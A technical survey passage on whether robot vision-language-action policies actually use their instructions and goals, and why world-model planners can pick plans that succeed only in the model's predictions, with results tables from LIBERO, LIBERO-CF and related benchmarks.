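Lian and colleagues trained the same type of model twice, with and without instructions, on recordings of a simulated humanoid robot. Across 24 kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, the model that saw only images succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for the model with instructions. This shows that the benchmark hardly requires language, but the model given instructions may still have used them.

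Fang and colleagues came closer to testing that by taking models trained with instructions and removing the instructions only at test time. Both groups used LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in four suites. In three suites each scene belongs to one task, while in LIBERO-Goal ten tasks share one scene. The table gives success rates in percent. Fang and colleagues' results in it are for π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model.

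| LIBERO suite | Lian and colleagues, trained with instructions | Lian and colleagues, trained without | π0.5 with instructions | π0.5, instructions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 | 98.8 | 68.2 |
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 56.6 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 | 92.4 | 71.6 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 | 98.0 | 10.2 |

The results fit the formula. When the scene reveals the task, a policy without instructions still succeeds most of the time. In LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal which of the ten tasks to do, the policy has to guess and is right about one time in ten.

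Chen, Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in a network about a seventieth the size of π0.5 (*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, 2026). Training it without instructions lowered success from 95.8% to 9.2% on LIBERO-Goal and by at most 11.2 points on the other suites. On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks in which each scene identifies its task, success rose by about 2.7 points without instructions.

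A wrong instruction can matter as little as a missing one. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *HumanoidToolBench*, trained GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, to choose tools and use them. In one fixed scene, the robot had to pick a tool and break two blocks of ice. They ran it 100 times with each of three instructions:

| Instruction | Success |
|---|---|
| "Pick the tool and break the ice blocks" | 77% |
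| "Break the ice blocks using a tool you pick" | 70% |
| "The weather is nice today" | 84% |

The seven-point difference between the first and last could easily be due to chance. The result shows that the model can complete this task without a relevant instruction. It doesn't show what the model would do if asked for another task in the same scene, since each training scene had only one task.

### Asking for something else in the same scene

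Fang and colleagues built a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, that keeps the LIBERO scenes but assigns new tasks that are possible there, such as picking up an object that had only been in the background. When given the new task, the model π0.5 completed it in 13.2% of attempts and completed the scene's old task in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% and the old one in 78.6%.

Some of these failures may reflect a lack of skill, because the models had little or no practice at the new tasks during fine-tuning. To check this, the researchers removed the old task's object from some of the scenes and kept the new instructions. Average success across three models rose from 20% to 40%. The models could therefore already do some of these tasks, and had failed at them because the old object was present.

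A policy can also respond to its instruction and still get the goal wrong. *BeTTER*, a benchmark in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), includes a coffee-making task with two objects, one above the other. The instruction identifies the target by position ("top", "bottom") or colour ("red", "blue"). The researchers rearranged the scene to create new combinations of instruction and layout, though each model had seen all the objects and locations in training. The table shows how often each model grasped the right object; guessing would give 50%.

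| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

GR00T-N1.6 scored 5% on both "red" and "blue". A model that ignored colour words would average about 50% across the two, so the words did affect it. In training, "red" had gone with a downward movement, and the model still moved down on "red" when the red object was on top. Being-H0.5 tended to grasp the upper object whatever the instruction.

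The two-room recordings allow the same mistake. Every recorded move with the goal (3,3) was a move right, so a policy could treat (3,3) as a command to move right and still fit all the data. Given the goal (3,3) at (3,1), such a policy would push against the wall.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated these two kinds of failure in six models by asking for a different object in an unchanged scene and recording where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT and two other models went to where the scene's original target had been, so the new instruction made little difference. Three models from the π family mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training, even if it was no longer there, because they had learned to associate the object's name with that location.

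Zhang and colleagues then examined how the instruction affects π0.5's movements. It can act through the image features, which carry information about where the named object is, or directly, through connections from the words to the actions. In 200 episodes with a moved target, the unmodified model reached the target 29 times. It reached the target 0 times when they blocked the path through the image features, and 64 times when they blocked the direct path. In the original scenes, blocking the direct path left 199 of 200 reaches intact. The model had therefore retained some ability to locate the object and use its location, but the direct path usually overrode it, which could not be seen while the object stayed in its usual place.

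### Acting without a task

If the instruction is missing, the safest behaviour is usually to wait. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models trained on LIBERO do so. The tests used 200 starting arrangements of the LIBERO-Goal kitchen and changed only the instruction between conditions. An episode counted as "not started" if the arm moved less than 5 cm, touched nothing and completed no task.

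With an empty instruction, all six models started moving in every episode, and five of them completed one of the kitchen's ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. When two versions of GR00T N1.7 were instructed to do something impossible with an object in the scene, they still completed some task in 61% to 73% of episodes. For these models, the instruction helped determine which task the robot carried out, but not whether it started moving.

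The unused-input argument also applies to this result. Every recording begins with an instruction and shows a robot at work, and some datasets leave out the steps in which the arm is still, so the data contains no example in which the right response to an input is to do nothing.

The researchers tried three fixes. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction stopped none of the models. The second fix was a gate that compares the planned movement with the one the model would make for an empty instruction, and holds the arm still if the two are nearly the same. It worked on empty or meaningless instructions for five of the six models. The third fix was to fine-tune GR00T N1.7 with 15% of the training instructions replaced by empty or irrelevant text, paired with the action of holding still. The model then no longer completed any task when given such text, but only one of three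 training runs kept the arm reliably in place, and the model still started on impossible requests.

### Policies that do use their goal

Other policies depend heavily on their goal input. Swaminathan and colleagues trained policies that receive the direction and distance to the goal in a learned space, then changed only the direction input, keeping each policy and its starting conditions fixed. In a U-shaped maze, three policies reached the goal in 45.8% of attempts across 42 combinations of start and goal and four initial headings. Reversing the direction reduced success to 0.2%, and giving the policies the direction for a different goal also lowered it substantially. In a task where a robot pushes a puck, reversal reduced success from 35.9% to 2.9%, although the robot still touched the puck often.

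This is strong evidence that the input controls the policy, but weaker evidence that the policy obeys it. A large drop would also occur if a reversed direction merely confused the policy, so the test does not show that the robot goes wherever a new input sends it. The wrong-goal condition is closer to editing the goal, but the reported figure is for reaching the original goal, not the substituted one.

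In an experiment on LIBERO-Goal cited by Jang, Choi and colleagues, Xie and Alanwar kept the starting scene but gave the instruction for another of the benchmark's ten tasks. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 97% of episodes. The same model almost never followed a new instruction in LIBERO-CF, so whether it obeys depends on the scene and the goal. Jang, Choi and colleagues also cite work by Jiang and colleagues in LIBERO-Object, where each scene had only one task. When the instruction named a different object, four models still went for the original target in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials.

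### Recording more than one task per scene

The simplest remedy is *counterfactual data*, which pairs a familiar scene with a different task and the actions that task requires. Fang and colleagues tested how much of it a robot needs. They fine-tuned π0.5 for a physical arm with 20 demonstrations of the main task in each scene and 0, 1 or 2 demonstrations of each alternative task. The table shows their combined results for four alternative tasks, with ten attempts at each, for the plain model and for one with a guidance method described below.

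| Demonstrations of each alternative task | Successes in 40 attempts, plain | Successes in 40 attempts, with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 30 |

Two demonstrations made a large difference, though the numbers are small and results varied by task. For the two tasks that differed only in which of three identical cups to pick up, the plain model with two demonstrations succeeded in just 6 of 20 attempts. The model had also trained on a large and varied robot dataset, so it probably already had most of the skills it needed.

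Collecting such data is expensive, because somebody has to record several tasks in every scene. Lian and colleagues consider it the fundamental solution, but they also propose a training method for recordings that already exist. It adds a bonus based on the ratio

log [ π(a|s,g) / p(a|s) ]

where p(a|s) is the probability of the action without the goal. Suppose 99 of 100 recordings through (3,2) have the goal (7,3). For those, a policy that uses the goal gains almost nothing on this measure, because log(1/0.99) is 0.01. For the one recording in which the robot moves up toward (3,3), it gains log(1/0.01), or 4.6. The ratio therefore gives extra weight to the rare cases where the goal changed the action. The actual method uses an approximation, which rewards the network if its internal action features help predict the instruction.

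On SimplerEnv, a simulated test that looks different from the training recordings, average success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%, with 2.3 points of the gain coming from an accompanying change to the network. On a physical arm that had to pick up one of four vegetables, success rose from 71 to 97 of 120 attempts. The method has the same limit as ordinary training. If the scene always determines the task, the ratio is zero for every recorded action, and the data don't show how the goal affects the action.

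### Amplifying the instruction's effect

Fang and colleagues' guidance leaves the trained model unchanged and corrects its output while the robot acts. It computes one action with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

With ω = 1, this is the ordinary policy. Suppose the robot at (3,2) can move in any direction and its goal is (3,3). Without the goal, the policy outputs (1, 0), one cell to the right. With the goal, it outputs (0.7, 0.4), which is still mostly right. Guidance with ω = 1.5 gives (0.55, 0.6), which is slightly more up than right. With ω = 3 it gives (0.1, 1.2), which is almost straight up but goes too far. Fang and colleagues also found that too much guidance made movements less accurate.

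On LIBERO-CF, guidance raised π0.5's success at the new tasks from 13.2% to 16.8% when both actions came from the same model, and to 21.7% when the second came from a separately trained image-only model. With the separate model, π0.5 did the old task 36.2% of the time, down from 60.9% but still more often than it did the new one. The extra computation raised the time for each group of 15 movements from 80 to about 130 milliseconds.

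Fang and colleagues also tried a variant that needs only one model. They fine-tuned it while randomly deleting instructions, as is common when training image generators, so that it could produce actions both with and without an instruction. In one suite of LIBERO-CF, success at the new tasks fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, because the deletions trained the model to act without instructions.

Guidance can only amplify an effect that already exists, so changing ω does nothing if the two outputs are identical. Guidance also amplifies mistaken effects, so a model that moves down in response to the word "red" would presumably do so more strongly.

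Zhang and colleagues' method addresses the second problem by treating the two paths inside π0.5 separately. The model builds each movement in small steps, and *v* is its prediction for one step. They measure how much *v* changes when they block the path through the image features, v_g, and the direct path, v_d. They then use

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d

where *a* strengthens the effect of locating the object and *b* weakens the pull toward its old location. On scenes with moved objects, π0.5 reached the target in 52.6% of attempts instead of 22.0%, and completed the task in 40.8% instead of 16.6%. It mostly kept its performance on the original tasks. The method depends on the model having kept its ability to find objects by name. The older π0 had lost this before the LIBERO training began, and blocking either path never led it to a moved target.

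### When a policy learns to obey

For a policy to learn to follow its goal, the main requirement is that the training data include the same state with different goals that call for different actions. Training on many goals does not guarantee this. Hindsight relabelling, for example, can assign many goals to each state, but if the robot has only taken one route from (1,1) to (7,3), the recorded move at (3,2) is right for every later cell on the route, so a policy can fit all the relabelled data without using the goal. Agents that collect their own data, like those of Swaminathan and colleagues, try varied moves toward varied targets, so their routes branch.

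In the training data, the goal also has to vary independently of any other cue the policy could use in its place. If the red object is sometimes above the blue one and sometimes below it, a robot cannot fit the data by moving down whenever the goal contains the word "red". If the robot should sometimes do nothing, the data also need examples of that, including requests it cannot carry out.

Even with suitable data, the goal input must contain enough information to act on. In *Lifting Embodied World Models for Planning and Control*, Wang, Darrell and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to predict a person's joint movements from first-person video. Giving it a picture of the view from the goal position reduced the average error in the joints' final positions only from 40.5 to 39.2 cm. Such a picture shows little of the person's own body, so it gives little information about the pose to reach.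 The researchers then marked the target positions of the hands, head and pelvis as coloured dots on the current image. In a policy that also received the body's recent poses, this reduced the error from 33.1 to 24.3 cm.

The network must also pass the goal to the parts that choose the action. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of their small policy on the same recordings. One passed every image feature to the action generator, while the other used the instruction to select a small set. When they changed the instruction but not the image, the visual input to the action generator changed by 5.4% in the first version and 49.7% in the second. On LIBERO-Goal, the first succeeded in 55.8% of attempts and the second in 95.8%.

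## Plans that reach the goal only in the model's predictions

A trained policy may not use its goal input, but a planner must, because it scores every plan with the cost module, and a new goal changes every score. However, the cost module scores predicted states, and whether the agent obeys the goal depends on what it does in the real environment. If the predictions are wrong, a planner can minimize the stated cost and still fail to reach the goal.

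### Why the best-scoring plan is often overrated

A plan's predicted score, where lower is better, is its true score plus an error. A plan can therefore score well because it is good or because the model underestimates its score, and a planner that keeps the lowest-scoring plans keeps both kinds.

Suppose the robot is at (3,3), beside the wall, with the goal at (7,3) and a horizon of four moves. The cost is again the squared straight-line distance to the goal, and the errors are made up for this example.

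| Plan | Cell the robot really reaches | True cost | Error | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down, right, right, right | (6,2) | 2 | +1 | 3 |
| down, right, right, up | (5,3) | 4 | +2 | 6 |
| down, right, up, right | (5,2) | 5 | +3 | 8 |
| down, up, down, right | (4,2) | 10 | +4 | 14 |
| left, down, right, right | (4,2) | 10 | +5 | 15 |
| up, up, up, up | (3,3) | 16 | −15 | 1 |

The errors add up to zero, so the model is right on average. Its one large error is on the last plan, in which the robot pushes against the top wall. The recordings hardly ever show this, and the model wrongly predicts that the robot will reach (6,3). A planner that samples only the first five plans picks the first, and the robot gets through the door. A planner that samples all six picks the last, and the robot doesn't move. The extra sample lowers the predicted cost from 3 to 1 but raises the true cost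 from 2 to 16.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, estimate its size for planners. If *N* plans are about equally good and their errors are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chosen plan looks better than it is by about

σ √(2 log N)

This is 3.4σ for 300 plans and 4.3σ for 9,000. An error that all plans share doesn't change which plan scores best. The formula assumes a fixed set of plans, but the cross-entropy method draws each new batch near the plans it just kept. In the example, it would then try more ways of pushing against the top wall.

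A model can predict recorded data accurately and still recommend a plan that fails. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which a model fits past data with arbitrarily small error, yet the decision it recommends has no value. The model's predictions are much less accurate for the decisions that optimization selects than for those in the data.

### Executing the plan after every round of search

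In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often plans made with published world models succeed in the model's predictions but fail in execution. They call such plans *adversarial*. The title refers to a known trick with image classifiers, in which a program adjusts an image until the classifier is confident that it shows a cat, though the result may be a mosaic of coloured blocks.

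The researchers began with DINO-WM on Wall, a task in which an agent must pass through a door to reach a goal, and with LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, which also involves a door, and Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube. Each task had 148 or 200 problems, each with its own start and goal, and the models' weights stayed fixed, so the success rate is a fair measure of obedience to the goal. The cross-entropy method sampled 300 plans in each of 30 rounds. After every round, the researchers executed the current plan in the simulator from the original starting position and compared the model's predicted cost with the cost of the state the simulator reached.

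The predicted cost fell throughout the search, by a factor of 30 to 200. On Wall, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. Success declined less on the other two tasks, from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom and from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube.

The *adversarial rate* is how often the final plan fails on problems that the plan from at least one round solved. On Wall, the planner solved 122 problems in at least one round, but its final plan failed on 64 of them, a rate of 52%. In all 61 Wall problems where the two plans could be compared, the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the successful one.

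Tian and colleagues ran this test on thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. They added a third model, JEPA-WM, which resembles DINO-WM but has a different predictor, and a second planner, MPPI, which weights its samples by score instead of keeping only the best. Seven combinations had rates from 14% to 68%. The other six had rates from 0% to 8%, so a long search doesn't always cause this damage.

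The Wall result comes from a mismatch in the published recordings, where the images show the agent moving two units per unit of action but the stored positions change by only one. The model learned both rates and underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent, so the planner chose actions that were too large. When the researchers retrained the model on corrected positions, success rose from 0.39 to 0.82 and the adversarial rate fell to 5%. The usual check had missed the fault because the model's error on its validation data was normal.

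### Why the model's own predictions don't expose the failure

Tian and colleagues tested whether several scores could detect a bad plan before it was executed, using problems that an earlier round had solved. They measured how well each score separated plans that still worked from plans that had turned adversarial. Their measure, the AUROC, is the probability that the score ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

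| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted end state from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other tests for unusual predictions | 0.56 | 0.63 |

These scores depend on the predicted trajectory, which the planner has optimized to look like a success. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted end as close to the training data as a real image would be. A person who inspected the goal and the predicted outcome would therefore find nothing wrong.

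The planned actions gave slightly better clues on Wall, with scores up to 0.63, because some were larger than any in the recordings. Limiting actions to the recorded range reduced the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%. It did not change the rate on Cube, where the failing plans mostly used ordinary actions in unusual combinations.

### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues' remedy is to check whether the planned actions match the movement the model predicts. They train a small network, *g*, on the recordings to infer the action taken between two consecutive states. During planning, *g* estimates which action would connect each pair of consecutive predicted states, and the planner penalizes the plan if the planned action differs from this estimate.

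The models they tested predict one state for every five actions, so *g* can't recover each action. On the grid, "right, up" and "up, right" both lead from (5,2) to (6,3), and the two end states don't reveal the order. They do reveal the sum, one cell right and one up. The check therefore compares only the sums:

r = (1/H) Σ ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖²

new cost = predicted cost + λr

Here s(aₜ) is the sum of the actions in block *t*, *H* is the number of blocks, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the four moves "up, up, up, up" form one block. Their sum is (0,4), but the model predicts a movement from (3,3) to (6,3), and *g* recovers (3,0) from that movement. The squared mismatch is 9 + 16 = 25. With λ = 0.2, the plan's cost rises from 1 to 6. The planner therefore chooses the route through the door, which has a cost of 3 and no penalty because its actions match its predicted movement.

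The check raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.76 without retraining the world model, and added at most 3.1% to planning time on the tasks where the researchers timed it. Stopping the search at its best round would have raised success only to 0.56. The table shows all thirteen combinations, each tested by executing a single plan without replanning.

| Model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success, planner alone | Success with check |
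|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher (two-joint arm) | Cross-entropy | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
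| LeWorldModel, PushT (pushing a block) | Cross-entropy | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The check helped most where the adversarial rate was high and gave no significant gain in the last six rows. Tian and colleagues recommend leaving those planners unchanged. The check works only if bad plans are less consistent with their own predictions than good ones. If the robot's model predicted that moving right would take it through the wall, the planned and recovered sums would probably agree, and the check would miss the error.

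Replanning also recovers much of the lost success. The standard procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 rounds, before the decline, and lets the agent plan again from where it ended up. Success after the second plan was 0.88 without the check and 0.89 with it. But on Cube, the check raised success from 0.70 to 0.81 even with replanning.

### When more search helps

In other experiments, longer searches improved results. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, compared a small search of 5 rounds of 64 samples with the standard 30 rounds of 300. With JEPA-WM, the larger search raised the success of a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4% on PushT and from 27.1% to 73.6% on Wall. They tested only these two sizes, so they would not have seen a peak in between. After the larger search, the score also mattered little in choosing among the final plans.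 On PointMaze, the best-scoring plan in the final batch succeeded in 75.7% of episodes and a random one in 76.9%.

Jia and colleagues tested whether failures came from the search or the score. They took tasks with a known solution and scored that solution the same way the planner scores its plans. If it scored better than every plan they had recorded from the search, the search had missed it. Otherwise, the score was at fault, because a bad plan had scored at least as well as the solution.

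On PushT, DINO-WM failed 34 of 96 tasks, and in 29 of those failures the known solution scored better than the planner's plan. A search four times larger raised successes from 62 to 70. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the planner failed 67 of 112 tasks, and in every failure it had tried a plan that scored at least as well as the known solution. The larger search improved the predicted score on 108 of the 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43.

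The Metaworld cost function separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when applied to the state the simulator reached, but only 0.54 when applied to the predicted state, so the cost function itself was not the problem. Jia and colleagues also stored the PushT predictor's weights at lower precision and left everything else unchanged. At four bits per weight, the share of failures caused by the score rose from 22% to 91%, which is good evidence that prediction errors cause this kind of failure.

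On Wall, Jia and colleagues attribute 19 of 25 failures to the search, which seems to contradict Tian and colleagues. Both can be right, because the model may overrate the final plan compared with an earlier one while the search also misses the route through the door, which would have scored better than either.

The type of plan matters as well as the number. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a planner that improves its plans by following the gradient of a cost function, on a task where a four-legged robot walks through a maze. Its world model ranked recorded action sequences moderately well, with a correlation of 0.41 between predicted and actual results. For plans produced by a long search, the correlation was −0.03. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to propose plans and used the world model mainly to choose among them.

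### Low prediction error and good decisions

Engineers usually train and evaluate a world model by its average prediction error, but this can mislead, as two invented models for the robot show. The robot is at (3,2), the goal is (7,3), and each model predicts where three plans end.

| Plan | True end and cost | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, right | (6,2), cost 2 | (5,2), cost 5 | (5.4, 2.4), cost 2.92 |
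| right, right, up | (5,3), cost 4 | (4,3), cost 9 | (5.6, 2.6), cost 2.12 |
| left, left, right | (2,2), cost 26 | (1,2), cost 37 | (2,2), cost 26 |

Model A predicts every outcome one cell too far left, so its mean squared error is 1, but planning with it still gives the best plan. Planning with Model B gives the wrong plan, even though its error is only 0.35.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, split the error into these two kinds. Let z₁ to z_K be the true outcomes of *K* plans from the same start, p₁ to p_K the predicted ones, and z̄ and p̄ their averages. Then

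(1/K) Σ ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + (1/K) Σ ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖²

The first term is the *centre error*, which all the plans share, and the second is the *response error*, which is the error in the predicted differences between plans. Model A has only centre error and Model B only response error. Centre error can still be harmful, since a shift of two cells down would make Model A rank the second plan highest.

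Min and colleagues tested four types of world model on four tasks, with 256 starting positions per task and 300 plans from each. Centre error was larger than response error in 14 of the 16 model-task combinations. They then used the true outcomes to correct each error separately. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting only the response error ranked the plans better, and put better plans in the top 30, than correcting only the centre error, even though it left more total error. No combination clearly showed the opposite. However, in a separate experiment with LeWorldModel, correcting the centre error worked better on two tasks, so there is no general rule about which error to correct.

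Their most extreme example is LeWorldModel without its penalty against collapse. Its prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but its planning success fell on every task.

A planner can also fail when its model's predictions are correct. On Cube, the distance to the goal image hardly tracked the cube's real distance from its target in any of the five model types tested, even when it was computed from the true outcomes. *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) describes one way this can happen. In a block-stacking task that required the robot's hand to end within 2 cm of its target, the hand position recovered from LeWorldModel's encodings was typically off by 3.2 cm. Training the model to encode the hand and object positions raised success by about 5 percentage points, from a baseline of 30%.

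Predicting the differences between plans more accurately has not yet reliably improved results in practice. Min and colleagues trained LeWorldModel's predictor with six objectives, in 72 runs. Some objectives reduced response error, but the ones they tested in full planning did not clearly improve success.

### Larger systems

Most of these experiments used small models in simulated tasks that last a few seconds, and the highest adversarial rates come from a task with faulty training data. The experiments show that the problem occurs in published models with standard planners, but they can't be used to predict how often a larger system would fail, because that depends on the system's errors and on how far its search goes beyond its training data.

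Jia and colleagues tested one much larger model, the billion-parameter V-JEPA 2-AC, in a simulated kitchen. The score caused every failure they classified. But the planner solved 80 of 90 tasks and a robot that stood still solved 69, so the test provides little evidence about difficult tasks.

In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), MuZero's learned model matched a perfect one in Go, even when MuZero searched for 10 seconds per move after training with about 0.1 seconds. On Atari games, the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found that play in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man got worse with thousands of simulations, while play in Go kept improving. MuZero learns from games played with its own planner, so a plan that exploits an error in the model can produce the data that corrects it. Planners that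 learn only from recordings can't correct errors this way.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall when a program generates many answers with a language model and keeps the one that a learned reward model scores highest. The quality of the chosen answer first improves as the number of answers grows, then declines. The size of the evaluated system does not remove the problem. However, these programs choose among finished answers and don't plan with a world model.

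In the simulated tasks, an agent that ends on the wrong side of the wall can usually plan again. When a plan can do permanent damage, such as breaking the vase in the doorway, the right measure is how often a single search produces an adversarial plan, not how often the agent succeeds after replanning.

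## What a learned goal vector refers to

A plan can unfold exactly as the model predicted and still miss what the person wanted if the goal vector refers to something else. A classical planner largely avoids this problem, since anyone with the problem file can look up which cell `(at robot c73)` names. Many learned systems store the goal as a few hundred numbers, with no file for looking up what they refer to. The second premise of the argument for goal slots is that people can tell what the slot's content refers to. For these systems, that takes some work to establish.

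### From a picture or a sentence to a vector

A planner given a photo as its goal ranks plans by how close their predicted end states are to the photo's vector, z_g. This closeness is the whole objective, because nobody writes a separate description of success.

A sentence's vector comes from a text network, which developers often train together with an image encoder on captioned pictures. "The robot is in the top row" is true of six cells in the two-room grid, but the sentence has only one vector, which will be nearer to the vectors for some of those cells than to others. A robot that maximizes nearness will therefore favor some of the six cells, even though the person expressed no preference among them.

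A goal-conditioned policy also receives a vector, but it doesn't have to compute a distance to it. Training alone determines how the policy uses the vector.

### Which states a vector stands for

A learned goal vector could refer to at least three things: the states that the encoder places near the vector, the states that the agent brings about when it receives the vector, or the states that the person meant. These can all differ, even on the grid.

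Suppose the encoder outputs the robot's coordinates, and someone specifies the goal with a photo of the robot at (5,3), just past the wall in the top row. In the encoder's output, (3,3), on the other side of the wall, and (7,3) are both at a squared distance of 4 from the goal, but the robot needs four moves to get there from (3,3) and only two from (7,3). A planner that looks one move ahead gets from (1,1) to (5,3), because every step on its route through the door lowers the squared distance. From (1,3), it follows the top row to (3,3) and stops, because the way to the door starts with a move down, which raises the squared distance from 4 to 5. Whether the robot reaches the goal therefore depends on its starting cell, even though the goal vector is the same.

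Learned encoders have the same trouble with walls. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) shows this by rendering a ball at every legal position in a maze, encoding each picture and measuring the distance from each encoding to that of one goal picture. These distances involve no predictions, so prediction errors cannot affect them. The distance is often informative close to the goal, but farther away it can be misleadingly small for a position that looks similar but is across a wall.

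The group that tested exact distances in mazes has since measured how quickly the signal fades. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, linked the recorded frames of several tasks into a graph, in which one hop usually takes five time steps. For a state *h* hops from a goal *g*, they took two neighbours, *u* and *u′*, of which *u* is truly closer to the goal, and computed

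ρ(h) = Pr[ ‖z_u − z_g‖² < ‖z_u′ − z_g‖² ]

A ρ of 1 means the distance always ranks the two neighbours correctly, and 0.5 is chance. In the navigation tasks, ρ was close to 1 beside the goal and between 0.50 and 0.59 six hops away. It fell this way for raw pixels and for five encoders, so the cause seems to be comparing whole images rather than a poorly trained encoder. In a medium-sized maze, LeWorldModel's planner reached 50% of goals 50 steps away and 13% of those 200 steps away.

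The remedy is to aim at a nearby recorded frame on the shortest path through the graph, then at another one further along. This raised success at 200 steps to 85% without retraining. The planner is then pursuing a vector that no person supplied, but the vector belongs to a recorded frame, which a person can at least look at.

### A photo shows more than the person meant

A photo of a finished task shows the object in its place, but also the robot's arm, the table and the light. Sakib and colleagues measured how much the arm's position affects the published JEPA-WM planner on nine object-handling tasks from the Metaworld benchmark. They first moved the hand 5 cm from its position in the goal photo and left the object in place. Then they left the hand in place and moved the object just far enough for the task to count as failed. The value the planner minimizes was 2.6 to 14 times higher with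 the hand misplaced than with the object misplaced. Minimizing it would therefore favor matching the arm's pose over finishing the task.

The planner solved none of 72 episodes, even with a perfect simulator in place of the world model's predictions. It solved 65 of the 72 when the researchers kept the same cost function but aimed at the frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration. Over such a short stretch, a hand that copies the recorded poses also moves the object as recorded. The arm's pose is a good stand-in for the task only when matching it also moves the object as the task requires.

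Sensor noise in the goal can also reduce a planner's success. Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz (2026), in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?*, trained planners that observe the scene as a cloud of 3D points instead of an image. When they degraded both the current scan and the goal scan, success was on average 6% lower, in relative terms, than when they degraded only the current scan.

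One fix is to let the person specify only the part of the goal they care about. Oberweger and colleagues trained a small network to turn a target position, such as the coordinates of a cube, into a goal vector. The position doesn't specify an arm pose, but the planner still compares whole scenes, so the network has to fill one in, using the current scene's vector as a second input. On the cube task, their best model succeeded in 82.4% of attempts, compared with 84.2% when given a full scan of the goal scene and 72.0% when the network did not receive the current scene. The person can read the goal as coordinates, but training the network requires recordings labelled with those coordinates.

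### Which details a vector can leave out

Ideally, a goal vector would keep all the information the agent needs and nothing else. Park and colleagues turn this into two conditions. A goal representation is *sufficient* if some policy given only the state and the representation performs as well as the best policy given the goal itself. It is *noise-invariant* if two observations of the same underlying situation, such as photos of one kitchen at noon and at dusk, get the same representation.

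Their *dual goal representation*, the list of distances from every state to the goal, meets both conditions:

φ(g) = ( d(s₁,g), d(s₂,g), …, d(s_K,g) )

Here d(s,g) is the number of steps on the shortest route from *s* to *g*, if actions have fixed outcomes. The table gives three of the nineteen numbers for three goals on the grid.

| Goal | Steps from (1,1) | Steps from (3,3) | Steps from (7,3) |
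|---|---|---|---|
| (5,3) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| (3,3) | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| (7,3) | 8 | 6 | 0 |

The squared distance from the row for (5,3) is 12 to the row for (7,3) and 36 to the row for (3,3), so the wall now affects the distance. The full list is sufficient because it includes the distance from each neighbouring cell, and the robot can move to the neighbour with the lowest number. The list is noise-invariant because the light in the photo doesn't change how long the trip takes. It would not solve the problem with the arm. Moving the arm takes time, so the distances depend on the arm's pose in the goal photo as much as on the object's position.

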